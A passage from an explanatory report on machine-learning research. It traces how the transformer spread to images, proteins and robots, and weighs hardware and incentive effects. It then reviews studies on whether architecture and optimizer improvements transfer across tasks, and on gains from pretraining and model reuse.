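Radford and colleagues also repeated their training method with a recurrent network in place of the transformer, and the average score fell by 5.6 points. This is fairly direct evidence that the transformer's design mattered. But their recurrent network had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so a better recurrent network might have closed part of the gap.

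### Images

Attention was hard to apply to images because of their size. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and attention between all of them would need about 2.5 billion scores per calculation. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This turns the same image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, which needs 38,416 scores.

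Dosovitskiy and colleagues' Vision Transformer turns each image patch into a vector, adds a vector for its position, and treats the patches as if they were words. The researchers followed the original transformer design as closely as they could. They took the sizes of two of their three models from BERT, and could use efficient software for language transformers almost unchanged.

At the time, most image recognition relied on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Their design usefully assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size.

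With more data, the Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks. After initial training on 303 million images, its largest version labelled 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly. A large convolutional network trained on the same images reached 87.54% and needed four times as much computation. The best convolutional network of the time held the previous record of 88.5%, but used about five times as much computation as the Vision Transformer. The improvement over that record was therefore mostly a reduction in computation.

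Other researchers soon added convolutions back into image models. *CvT* (2021) combines them with a transformer and reports 87.7% accuracy on ImageNet after initial training on a larger public set of images. A Vision Transformer with similar size, computation and training data reached 85.2%. The older knowledge about images built into convolutions was still useful to researchers who had adopted the transformer.

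### Proteins, image generators and robots

Adapting attention to proteins required far more invention. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a convolutional network. For AlphaFold 2, John Jumper and colleagues switched to attention. They arranged the chain and related chains from other species in a table, with one chain per row, and applied attention along the rows and down the columns.

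A table of chains doesn't contain geometry, so Jumper and colleagues added a second table with an entry for each pair of amino acids. The network updates the pairs in groups of three, because the three distances in a triangle have to be consistent. The researchers also designed a form of attention that gives the same result however the protein is rotated. In a blind test in 2020, the median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Attention was only one part of the system that produced this result.

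Transformers were easier to adapt to image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. Until 2022, the network that removed the noise was usually convolutional. William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced it with a transformer that worked on patches, as in the Vision Transformer. They first compressed each image, then cut the compressed version into 256 patches. The network also needed the amount of remaining noise and the subject of the picture as inputs, so they used these to rescale the numbers inside each layer.

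The diffusion transformer scored 2.27 on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. That was a large improvement over the best earlier diffusion model, which scored 3.60, but a tiny one over the best model of another type, which scored 2.30. In 2024, OpenAI used the same approach for video in its Sora model, with patches that cover several frames.

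To build RT-2 (2023), a system for controlling robots, Google DeepMind reused whole trained transformers that could already answer questions about pictures. It described each robot movement with eight numbers, rounded to a limited set of levels, so that the model could produce movements in the same way as text. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the robots succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, the previous system.

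RT-1 was a transformer too, so the design can't explain that difference, which more likely came from what the larger models had learned from text and images on the web. Writing movements as text made RT-2 slow, and its largest version could send only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, therefore gave its π0.5 model (2025) an extra component that generates smooth movements with a method related to diffusion. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) adapts the company's general-purpose Gemini model to robots.

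### How far the design spread

In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) collected 39,116 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022 and had a language model identify the type of network from each title and abstract. The share that used recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022. The transformer's share rose from zero in 2013 to 47% in 2022.

The figures are approximate because the labels depend on what authors mention in their abstracts. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues asked two people to read about 100 abstracts and judge whether each paper's method relied on recurrence. The language models agreed with the final human labels in 74% of cases, or 88% excluding papers to which the question didn't really apply.

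Reliance on recurrence peaked in early 2016, more than a year before the transformer appeared. Some researchers may have been leaving recurrent networks anyway, for example to use convolutional translation programs such as ConvS2S. The transformer probably accelerated a change that had already begun.

Outside language processing, the available counts are less specific. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains of science since 2015. Deep learning includes convolutional and recurrent networks, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the growth involved transformers.

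### How much of the gain came from the design?

Widespread use is weak evidence of a large benefit. Researchers often adopted transformers along with larger datasets, more computation and better training methods, and any of these could have produced the improved results.

Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this for images in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained an unchanged NFNet, a purely convolutional design from about the same time as the Vision Transformer, on roughly 4 billion labelled images. They then compared its results with published results for vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation.

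| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Initial training (core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Computation is measured in hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip, and the figures for the transformers are estimates. A small change to the final stage of training raised the convolutional network's score to 90.4%. Without the extra images, the best result for this family of networks had been 86.8%. More data and computation therefore added more than three percentage points, while the choice between convolution and attention made almost no difference.

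The comparison covers a single benchmark, and the networks learned from slightly different sets of images. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers have the practical advantage of using similar components for images, text and other kinds of data. Someone who wants one model to handle both pictures and questions about them may reasonably prefer a transformer, even if it is no better at recognizing pictures.

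*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) traces the difference to particular design and training choices. It started with an ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-50, and changed it step by step to resemble a vision transformer, without adding attention. Updated training methods alone raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. The small version of the finished design, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, slightly above the 81.3% of a comparable transformer.

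This result reduces the credit due to attention, but it is also an example of the shoulders effect, because research on transformers had produced design and training ideas that improved convolutional networks. A count of papers that use transformers would miss that benefit, and it would overstate the value of transformers where a convolutional network would have done just as well.

### Whether hardware chose the winner

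Researchers may have chosen transformers partly because the models suited the available chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. By 1989, researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, which is still the standard method. But ordinary processors were badly suited to matrix multiplication, and deep networks didn't become popular until researchers tried graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

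The transformer suits such chips well, partly by design. Bahdanau and colleagues had scored the relevance of words with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied queries by keys instead, in part because programmers had already written very fast code for matrix multiplication.

In the figures from Smith and colleagues, the ranking of the two networks by computing time depends on the chip. On TPU-v4 chips, the convolutional network needed slightly less time than ViT-g/14. On the older TPU-v3, it would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently leaving out the thousands), while ViT-g/14 took 210,000.

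A design that makes good use of existing chips benefits the people who have them, but ideas that don't suit those chips may never get a fair test. Hooker cites capsule networks, which their inventors hoped would handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and TPUs. She concedes that nobody can know whether they would have succeeded on other hardware.

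A good reply to this concern is that shared tools lower everyone's costs. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. If five fields each needed their own chip, they would pay that five times, but if all five use transformers, they can share one. Fields can share software too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could run image models on code written for language. An engineer who makes attention faster now helps people who work on text, images and proteins.

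The sharing also makes the transformer harder to abandon. Someone with a different design has to compete with the chips, code and experience that thousands of others have built up. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the hardware lottery as both a help and a risk. Concentrating on designs that suit current chips can speed up progress, but it may also lock researchers into transformers and leave alternatives, such as generating text by diffusion, without efficient hardware.

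According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, by developing methods for chips that aren't yet widely available and so helping to create a market for them. This is easier for large companies than for a small group with an unusual idea. Hooker notes that a chip makes economic sense only if its intended use will last more than three years, so manufacturers have good reason to wait until a design is established.

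### Whether success narrows the search

Habits and incentives can also favour a design, as Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue about deep learning in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes their argument that methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded quickly after about 2014, partly because the usual benchmarks reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably increase with more computation. Koch and Peterson write that if researchers need record scores to publish in prestigious places, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

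The transformer's success is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Recurrent networks were the proven method in 2016, and within six years most researchers in language processing had abandoned them. Benchmarks probably helped, because newcomers could use them to show that their design was better. But transformers and recurrent networks are both neural networks that learn in much the same way and run on the same chips. Benchmarks may make it easy to switch between similar designs and hard to try less similar ones.

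Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for signs of narrowing in 7.2 million computer science papers. They measured how unevenly attention is spread across keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same eight years.

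Lu and colleagues also treated every noun that became established in abstracts as an idea. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, a convolutional network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The number of nouns in active use grew toward a higher ceiling after each breakthrough but later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough absorbs more of the field's attention and so depletes the variety of ideas needed for the next one.

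The evidence for narrowing is better than that for exhaustion. Nouns are a poor measure of ideas. "Attention" was a common word long before 2014, so it would not have counted as new when Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it to translation. Chatbots may also have made abstracts more alike since 2022. The narrowing began in 2017, but that doesn't prove that the transformer caused it. Of the authors who changed subfield, 54% moved into AI, but that figure covers the whole period since 1990, and AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year of that period.

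Old ideas survive when researchers lose interest in them. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks were themselves a minority pursuit for decades before they returned. But a method can lose practical support, such as maintained software and people who know how to make it work.

Concentration could affect both exponents in the idea production function. If more people work on variations of one design, they are more likely to duplicate one another's results, which lowers λ. They may also leave fewer distinct methods to combine, which would make later research harder and lower φ. But a shared design also lets more researchers use each improvement, which raises φ. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

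### The transformer in 2026

The transformer's main weakness is that long texts take a lot of memory and computation. To produce each new word, the model compares a query with the keys of all the earlier words, so it has to keep their keys and values in memory. A text of 100,000 words takes a hundred times as much of this memory as one of 1,000 words, and about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

Linear attention avoids this by leaving out the softmax. The output for a query q is then

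(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + ...

where k and v are the keys and values of the earlier words. The query appears in every term, so the model can add up the products of keys and values in advance:

S = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + ...

Multiplying q by the matrix S gives the same output. Each new word adds one term to S, and the model no longer needs to keep the separate keys and values. If each key and each value has 64 entries, S contains 4,096 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 128 numbers for each word, so it stores more than 4,096 once a text has over 32 words, and more than 3,000 times as many at 100,000 words.

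This brings back recurrence, since S is a running summary that the model updates word by word. It also brings back the old problem that once the model has added everything together, it can't look up a single earlier word exactly, such as a name or a phone number. State-space models, such as Mamba, have a similar strength and weakness because they also carry a summary of fixed size, but they derive the rule for updating it from equations that describe how a system changes over time.

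Many developers therefore combine the two approaches. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alternates three layers of linear attention with one layer that can look up individual words. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has the same ratio. If all the layers are otherwise alike, this ratio cuts the memory that grows with the text to about a quarter. Jamba has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. Other models mix two kinds of attention. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 3 as alternating between attention to nearby words and attention to the whole text.

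Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 model releases from 14 families. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. They chose the releases by hand and counted mixtures of local and global attention as hybrids, so the figures overstate the move away from pure attention. The figures also cover only models whose developers have published the design.

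Tan and colleagues also list 11 of the strongest downloadable models as of September 2026. Five include linear-attention layers, and the other six rely on various forms of attention alone. All 11 can still look up individual words. MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved from a hybrid with linear attention back to full attention, and then to a mixture of full attention and a form that looks up only selected parts of the text.

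The spread of hybrids is evidence that researchers aren't completely locked into the 2017 design. But the alternatives have had to fit the same chips. Mamba-2, for example, updates its summary in a restricted way so that it can do much of its work as matrix multiplication, the operation that helped the transformer succeed.

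## How often do improvements carry over from one machine-learning task to another?

The history of the transformer is poor evidence of how often improvements carry over to other tasks, because the transformer became famous for doing so. Few people write histories of methods that worked on only one task. A fair test is to take a list of improvements, try each one in a new setting and count how many still help. Several teams have done this for image recognition and language models.

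Some of these tests moved a method to new data, while others rebuilt it in different software or used it on a larger model. New software and larger models aren't new tasks, but they're relevant because a method that stops helping when someone else rebuilds it is unlikely to help in another field. The lists contain only published methods, which had already worked at least once, and leave out ideas that failed in private. The success rate among all ideas researchers try is therefore probably lower than in these tests.

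### Image models on new images

For years, researchers in image recognition measured progress mainly by accuracy on ImageNet. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, checked whether that progress carried over to other images. They tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, including images of food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures.

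They first kept each trained network unchanged and fitted only a simple classifier to its output. Across the 16 networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99. When they instead continued training the whole network on the new images, the correlation was 0.96.

Both figures partly reflect what the networks had already learned from ImageNet. To test the designs alone, Kornblith and colleagues trained each network from scratch, which lowered the correlation to 0.55. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with the most training images but only 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, and the lower figure could be due to chance. Better designs therefore did carry over, at least where there was enough data to train them.

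Some training techniques did not carry over to other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues identified four common training choices that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the networks much worse on other datasets when the networks were left unaltered. One was label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers. Together, the four choices mattered about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. They did less harm when the whole network continued training on the new images.

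The 12 datasets all consisted of images from the web, often found with a search engine. In a follow-up, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) therefore repeated the test on six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They used 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, including three vision transformers.

The table shows the average gain on each dataset for every ten percentage points of extra ImageNet accuracy, among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

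| Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in photographs from camera traps | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | about 0 |

On the last four tasks, designs newer than VGG, a network from the mid-2010s, brought little or no progress. The trend was clearer when Fang and colleagues included older, weaker models, so early improvements on ImageNet may have been more general than later ones.

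A flat result could also mean that a task has no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues could rule this out for eye damage because the dataset came from a public competition, where the winning entry scored 0.936 (1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians' grades). With larger images, extra data and more varied training examples, their ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Varying the colours and angles of the training images by itself raised the score by about 0.03. Task-specific work still improved scores after better general designs had stopped helping. The satellite images had no competition score for comparison, and accuracy on them may have reached its limit.

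The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. A correlation measures how consistently better ImageNet models also do better on other datasets, not how much better they do, and averaging over 12 datasets removes much of the chance variation. But Fang and colleagues' results are more relevant to someone with a practical problem who wants to know how much a newer model would help.

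### Changes to the transformer

Researchers proposed many changes to the transformer in its first few years, but the most widely used models adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt the proposed designs in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each design with a nearly unmodified transformer of 223 million parameters, the numbers set during training. They used the same training settings almost throughout, and in most cases roughly matched either the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

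The results cover 51 variants, of which 15 finished the main round of training with a lower loss than the unmodified transformer. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Five of the 15 were versions of one idea, the gated activation function, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part's output gets through. Some of the other gains were small enough to be due to chance.

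The table shows a selection. Except for loss, higher scores are better.

| Design | Loss | Language understanding | Summarization | Question answering | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified transformer | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 23.02 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 24.34 | 27.02 |
| RMS normalization | 1.821 | 75.45 | 17.94 | 24.07 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 18.02 | 26.19 | 26.81 |
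| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.67 | 10.76 | 24.07 | 26.58 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.31 | 10.40 | 21.16 | 26.80 |

SwiGLU, one of the gated functions, helped on all four tasks. So did RMS normalization, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network at a similar size, and the Switch Transformer, which has about five times as many parameters but uses only some of them for each word. Other changes helped on one task but seriously hurt results elsewhere. Transparent attention, for example, slightly improved translation but cut the summarization score by about 40%.

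Most changes that helped with any task helped with several. The main obstacle was getting a change to work in the new codebase. The successful designs were mostly small adjustments, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, or designs whose inventors had developed them in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This last group suggests that some improvements depend on details of their inventors' software, which a published description may leave out.

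Mistakes in rebuilding the designs could have produced the same pattern. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Poor settings could also have produced the pattern, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its initial result, and the best still had a higher loss (2.265) than the unmodified transformer (2.182) after the same amount of training.

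### A repeat with newer models

SwiGLU and RMS normalization, two of the changes that succeeded in 2021, are now standard in models such as Llama and Qwen. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its starting design. Each newer change therefore had to improve on a design that already included some of the best earlier ones, which is a small example of fishing out.

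Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes (they report 20, counting the unmodified model). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged each model's scores on 12 language tests.

Identical designs get different scores when training starts from different random numbers. Three runs of the unmodified model averaged 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5% on the tests, and Zhao and colleagues used this spread to judge which differences could be chance. Six changes gave scores above the range that chance could explain, seven within it, and six below it.

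With 19 comparisons, luck alone would make at least one change with no real effect look important about 62% of the time. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its numbers. When they moved to models with 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts. Softpick still worked, with a gain of just under one percentage point at both model sizes.

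Even Softpick's success is a little uncertain, because the correction treats the spread of three runs as if it were known exactly. Directly comparing three Softpick runs with three unmodified runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19, to allow for the number of changes tested, gives about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

But such a strict test can miss small, real improvements. At 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues successfully trained models with seven of the more promising changes, and all seven beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain came from a combination that hadn't been distinguishable from chance at the smaller size. All seven were compared with the same single run of the unmodified model, so if that run was unlucky, they would all look better than they are. Still, 0.9 points is more than four times the typical variation between runs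 of the smaller model, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and many of the changes probably help a little.

An improvement can also fail to carry over from one measure to another. In the 2021 results, designs with a lower loss usually did better on other tasks, though the link was weaker for question answering than for language understanding. Zhao and colleagues found large exceptions. For example, replacing softmax with a function that treats each word separately raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

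Both studies used fixed settings, which puts some methods at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues also note that the inventors of two of the failed changes had reported benefits in much larger models, so either change might still be valuable there. But a method that needs its own settings or a very large model is less useful to most later researchers than one that works straight away.

### Faster training

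An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors. Almost any neural network can use any optimizer, so a better one ought to be useful for many tasks. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. The developers of ten newer optimizers have claimed 1.4 to 3 times speed-ups over AdamW, most often 2 times.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of them from that list, and tuned each one separately. It found that many of the claims relied on a badly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing just one of these settings, the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of the claimed speed-ups.

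None of the alternative optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones were 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. A speedup of 1.1 times cuts the training data needed by 9%, while a speedup of 2 times would halve it.

The ranking of optimizers may also depend on a laboratory's equipment. Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of AdamW beat the optimizer Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat one of the two. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Laboratories with many chips tend to use larger amounts, which suit Muon better. Moonshot AI, a major developer, had already trained its large Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon before either comparison appeared.

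### Where the large gains came from

Small gains like these are hard to reconcile with how much more efficient language models have become. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the total efficiency gain using 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation in which loss depends on a model's size, its training data and its publication date. If newer models did better than their size and data would predict, the researchers attributed the difference to better algorithms.

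By this method, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.5 months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 22 months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. They also suspected that some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

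Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual improvements. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
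| Rescaling numbers before each main calculation, not after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions, instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of an ungated function | 1.17 times |
| RMS normalization instead of layer normalization | 1.09 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | less than 1.05 times |

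Even these modest gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product. If the separate gains from the newer activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule multiplied, a modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with the older versions of all four. Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33 times, or 2.7 times by an alternative method. They suggest that one old component in a modern design does extra harm because it doesn't fit the other parts.

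### How the transformer's advantage grows

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. For each design, the results fit the equation

loss - 1.9 = a × C^(-α)

C is the computation used in training and a is a constant. The 1.9 is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α (alpha) determines how fast extra computation reduces the rest of the loss. It is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

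Setting the losses of the modern transformer and the LSTM equal shows how much computation the LSTM needs to keep up:

C for the LSTM ∝ (C for the transformer)^(0.093/0.067) ≈ (C for the transformer)^1.39

If the transformer gets ten times as much computation, the LSTM needs about 24 times (10^1.39) as much as it did before to match it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its computation. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. The difference between the two transformers hardly grew.

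A larger training budget thus makes the transformer more valuable without any new discovery. For the budgets typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or 3,360 before rounding. The 352 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The 3.7 comes from a 2022 discovery about how to divide computation between a larger model and more training data. The 2.6 covers everything else they counted, including an estimate from other studies for designs like the Switch Transformer.

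Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The logarithm of the transformer's gain (352 times) is 72% of the logarithm of the total gain (3,360 times), so they attribute 72% of the progress to the transformer. They attribute another 16% to the better division of computation and 12% to all the other improvements. For someone with only 10^16 operations available, the total gain would be about 20 times rather than 3,360.

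The 72% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 assume that the same trend holds for about 65,000 times as much computation. Even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total gain would be 485 times if the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860 times if it were 25% larger. In both cases, the transformer and the better division of computation would together still account for most of the gain.

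The baseline may be too weak here, as it was for AdamW. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published little about training large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the adjustments for both designs, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might make LSTMs scale better. If so, they overestimated the transformer's advantage.

Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from 2024. Better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues left both out because the evidence was too uncertain, but cited estimates of up to 3 times and about 1.7 times, which multiply to up to about 5. They also cited Whitfill (2025), who argued that the 22,000 could be about ten times too high because newer models also tend to be larger. On the other hand, *A Rosetta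 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks and found efficiency improving somewhat faster than earlier work had suggested.

The dependence on computation also affects estimates of φ. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, and its training budget grows as fast as the budgets of notable models have. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay the same relative to an ordinary transformer. An economist who measured the knowledge stock by the comparison with LSTMs would record rapid progress in years when nobody had discovered anything, and would credit it to research or earlier ideas instead of spending on chips.

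### A few general methods

If the transformer accounts for anywhere near 72% of the gains, most of the benefit of reuse in language models comes from very few methods. An average can then misrepresent the typical improvement. Suppose researchers make 100 improvements. Each helps with its intended task, and two also help with 100 other tasks each. The average is three uses per improvement, even though 98 of the 100 have only one use.

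The evidence for this lopsided pattern is strongest in language-model training. Smith and colleagues' comparison suggests that image-recognition researchers gained far less than a 352-fold improvement when they adopted the transformer.

Local improvements may also matter more than these tests suggest, because general methods are partly built from them. Attention began as an addition to recurrent neural networks for translation, and the transformer's residual connections came from image recognition. A transfer test in 2015 might well have ranked attention as one useful adjustment among several. As in Arthur and Polak's simulation of logic circuits, it can be hard to tell which parts will matter until someone builds the next design.

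If rare methods produce most of the gains, a decade of data may include the arrival of only one or two of them. Estimates of φ from such a short period will then depend heavily on whether one happened to appear in it. Frequent papers with small improvements also do little to help predict when the next general method will appear.

Researchers without much computation may have trouble recognizing a method whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer's advantage was easy to notice because it was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest comparisons. A design that matched its rivals in small models, and outperformed them only with thousands of times more computation, would look like the many changes that made no difference.

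## What do researchers gain by reusing trained models, code and data?

Narang and colleagues had to rebuild each change to the transformer before they could test it. Machine learning researchers can often skip that kind of work because they can reuse a trained model as well as the idea behind it. A trained model's parameters, or weights, fit in a file that anyone who has it can copy almost for free. A researcher who starts from someone else's weights benefits from the computation and data used to train them.

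### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The usual way to reuse a model has two stages. Pretraining is a long, general round of training on a large amount of data. In fine-tuning, a researcher continues the training with a smaller set of examples from a particular task. GPT and BERT both work this way. So does ULMFiT, an LSTM from the same year that Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, used to sort texts into categories:

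1. Train the model to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which contain about 103 million words.
2. Continue the same training on text from the task, such as film reviews. This step needs no labels.
3. Add two new layers that choose a category, such as "positive" or "negative", and train the model on labelled examples.

In the third step, the model can easily lose what it learned in the first two. Howard and Ruder therefore began by adjusting only the last layers, then added the earlier layers one at a time. They also made smaller adjustments to the earlier layers, which hold more general knowledge.

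With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. With 100 labelled news articles, it matched a model trained from scratch on 2,000. When the second step also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews or 100,000 unlabelled articles, 100 labelled examples were enough to match a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews or 5,000 labelled articles. These larger savings come only partly from the Wikipedia model, because the unlabelled text belonged to the task itself.

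The table shows the two sources separately for the full sets of labelled examples. The fourth column covers models that skipped the Wikipedia step but apparently kept the second.

| Task | Labelled examples | Error from scratch | Error with task text only | Error with Wikipedia too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 5,500 | 13.36% | 10.67% | 5.69% |
| Judging film reviews | 25,000 | 9.93% | 5.63% | 5.00% |
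| Sorting news by topic | 120,000 | 6.81% | 5.52% | 5.38% |

Wikipedia pretraining cut the remaining errors by 47% on the smallest set, 11% on the middle one and 3% on the largest. The tasks differ in more than size, but the pattern makes sense because a researcher with plenty of examples needs less knowledge from elsewhere.

Howard and Ruder published both the model and their code. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) used the downloaded Wikipedia model instead of training one and reran the published code for the other steps, though its results were somewhat worse than the original ones. *Natural language processing of MIMIC-III clinical notes for identifying diagnosis and procedures* (2019) reports that other researchers adapted ULMFiT to find drug side effects in tweets, classify patents and pick out suggestions in text.

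### Better results or faster ones

A pretrained model may reach a good result sooner without reaching a better one in the end. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this for object detection, in which a program finds the objects in a photograph and draws boxes around them. Researchers usually started from a network already trained to label ImageNet photographs. He and colleagues trained the same detector twice, starting once from such a network and once from random numbers.

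After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector had an average precision of 40.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the one without pretraining had 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Pretraining saved time but didn't improve the final result.

The answer changed with less data. The table shows each detector's score after it had trained long enough to reach its best or nearly its best result.

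| Training images | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
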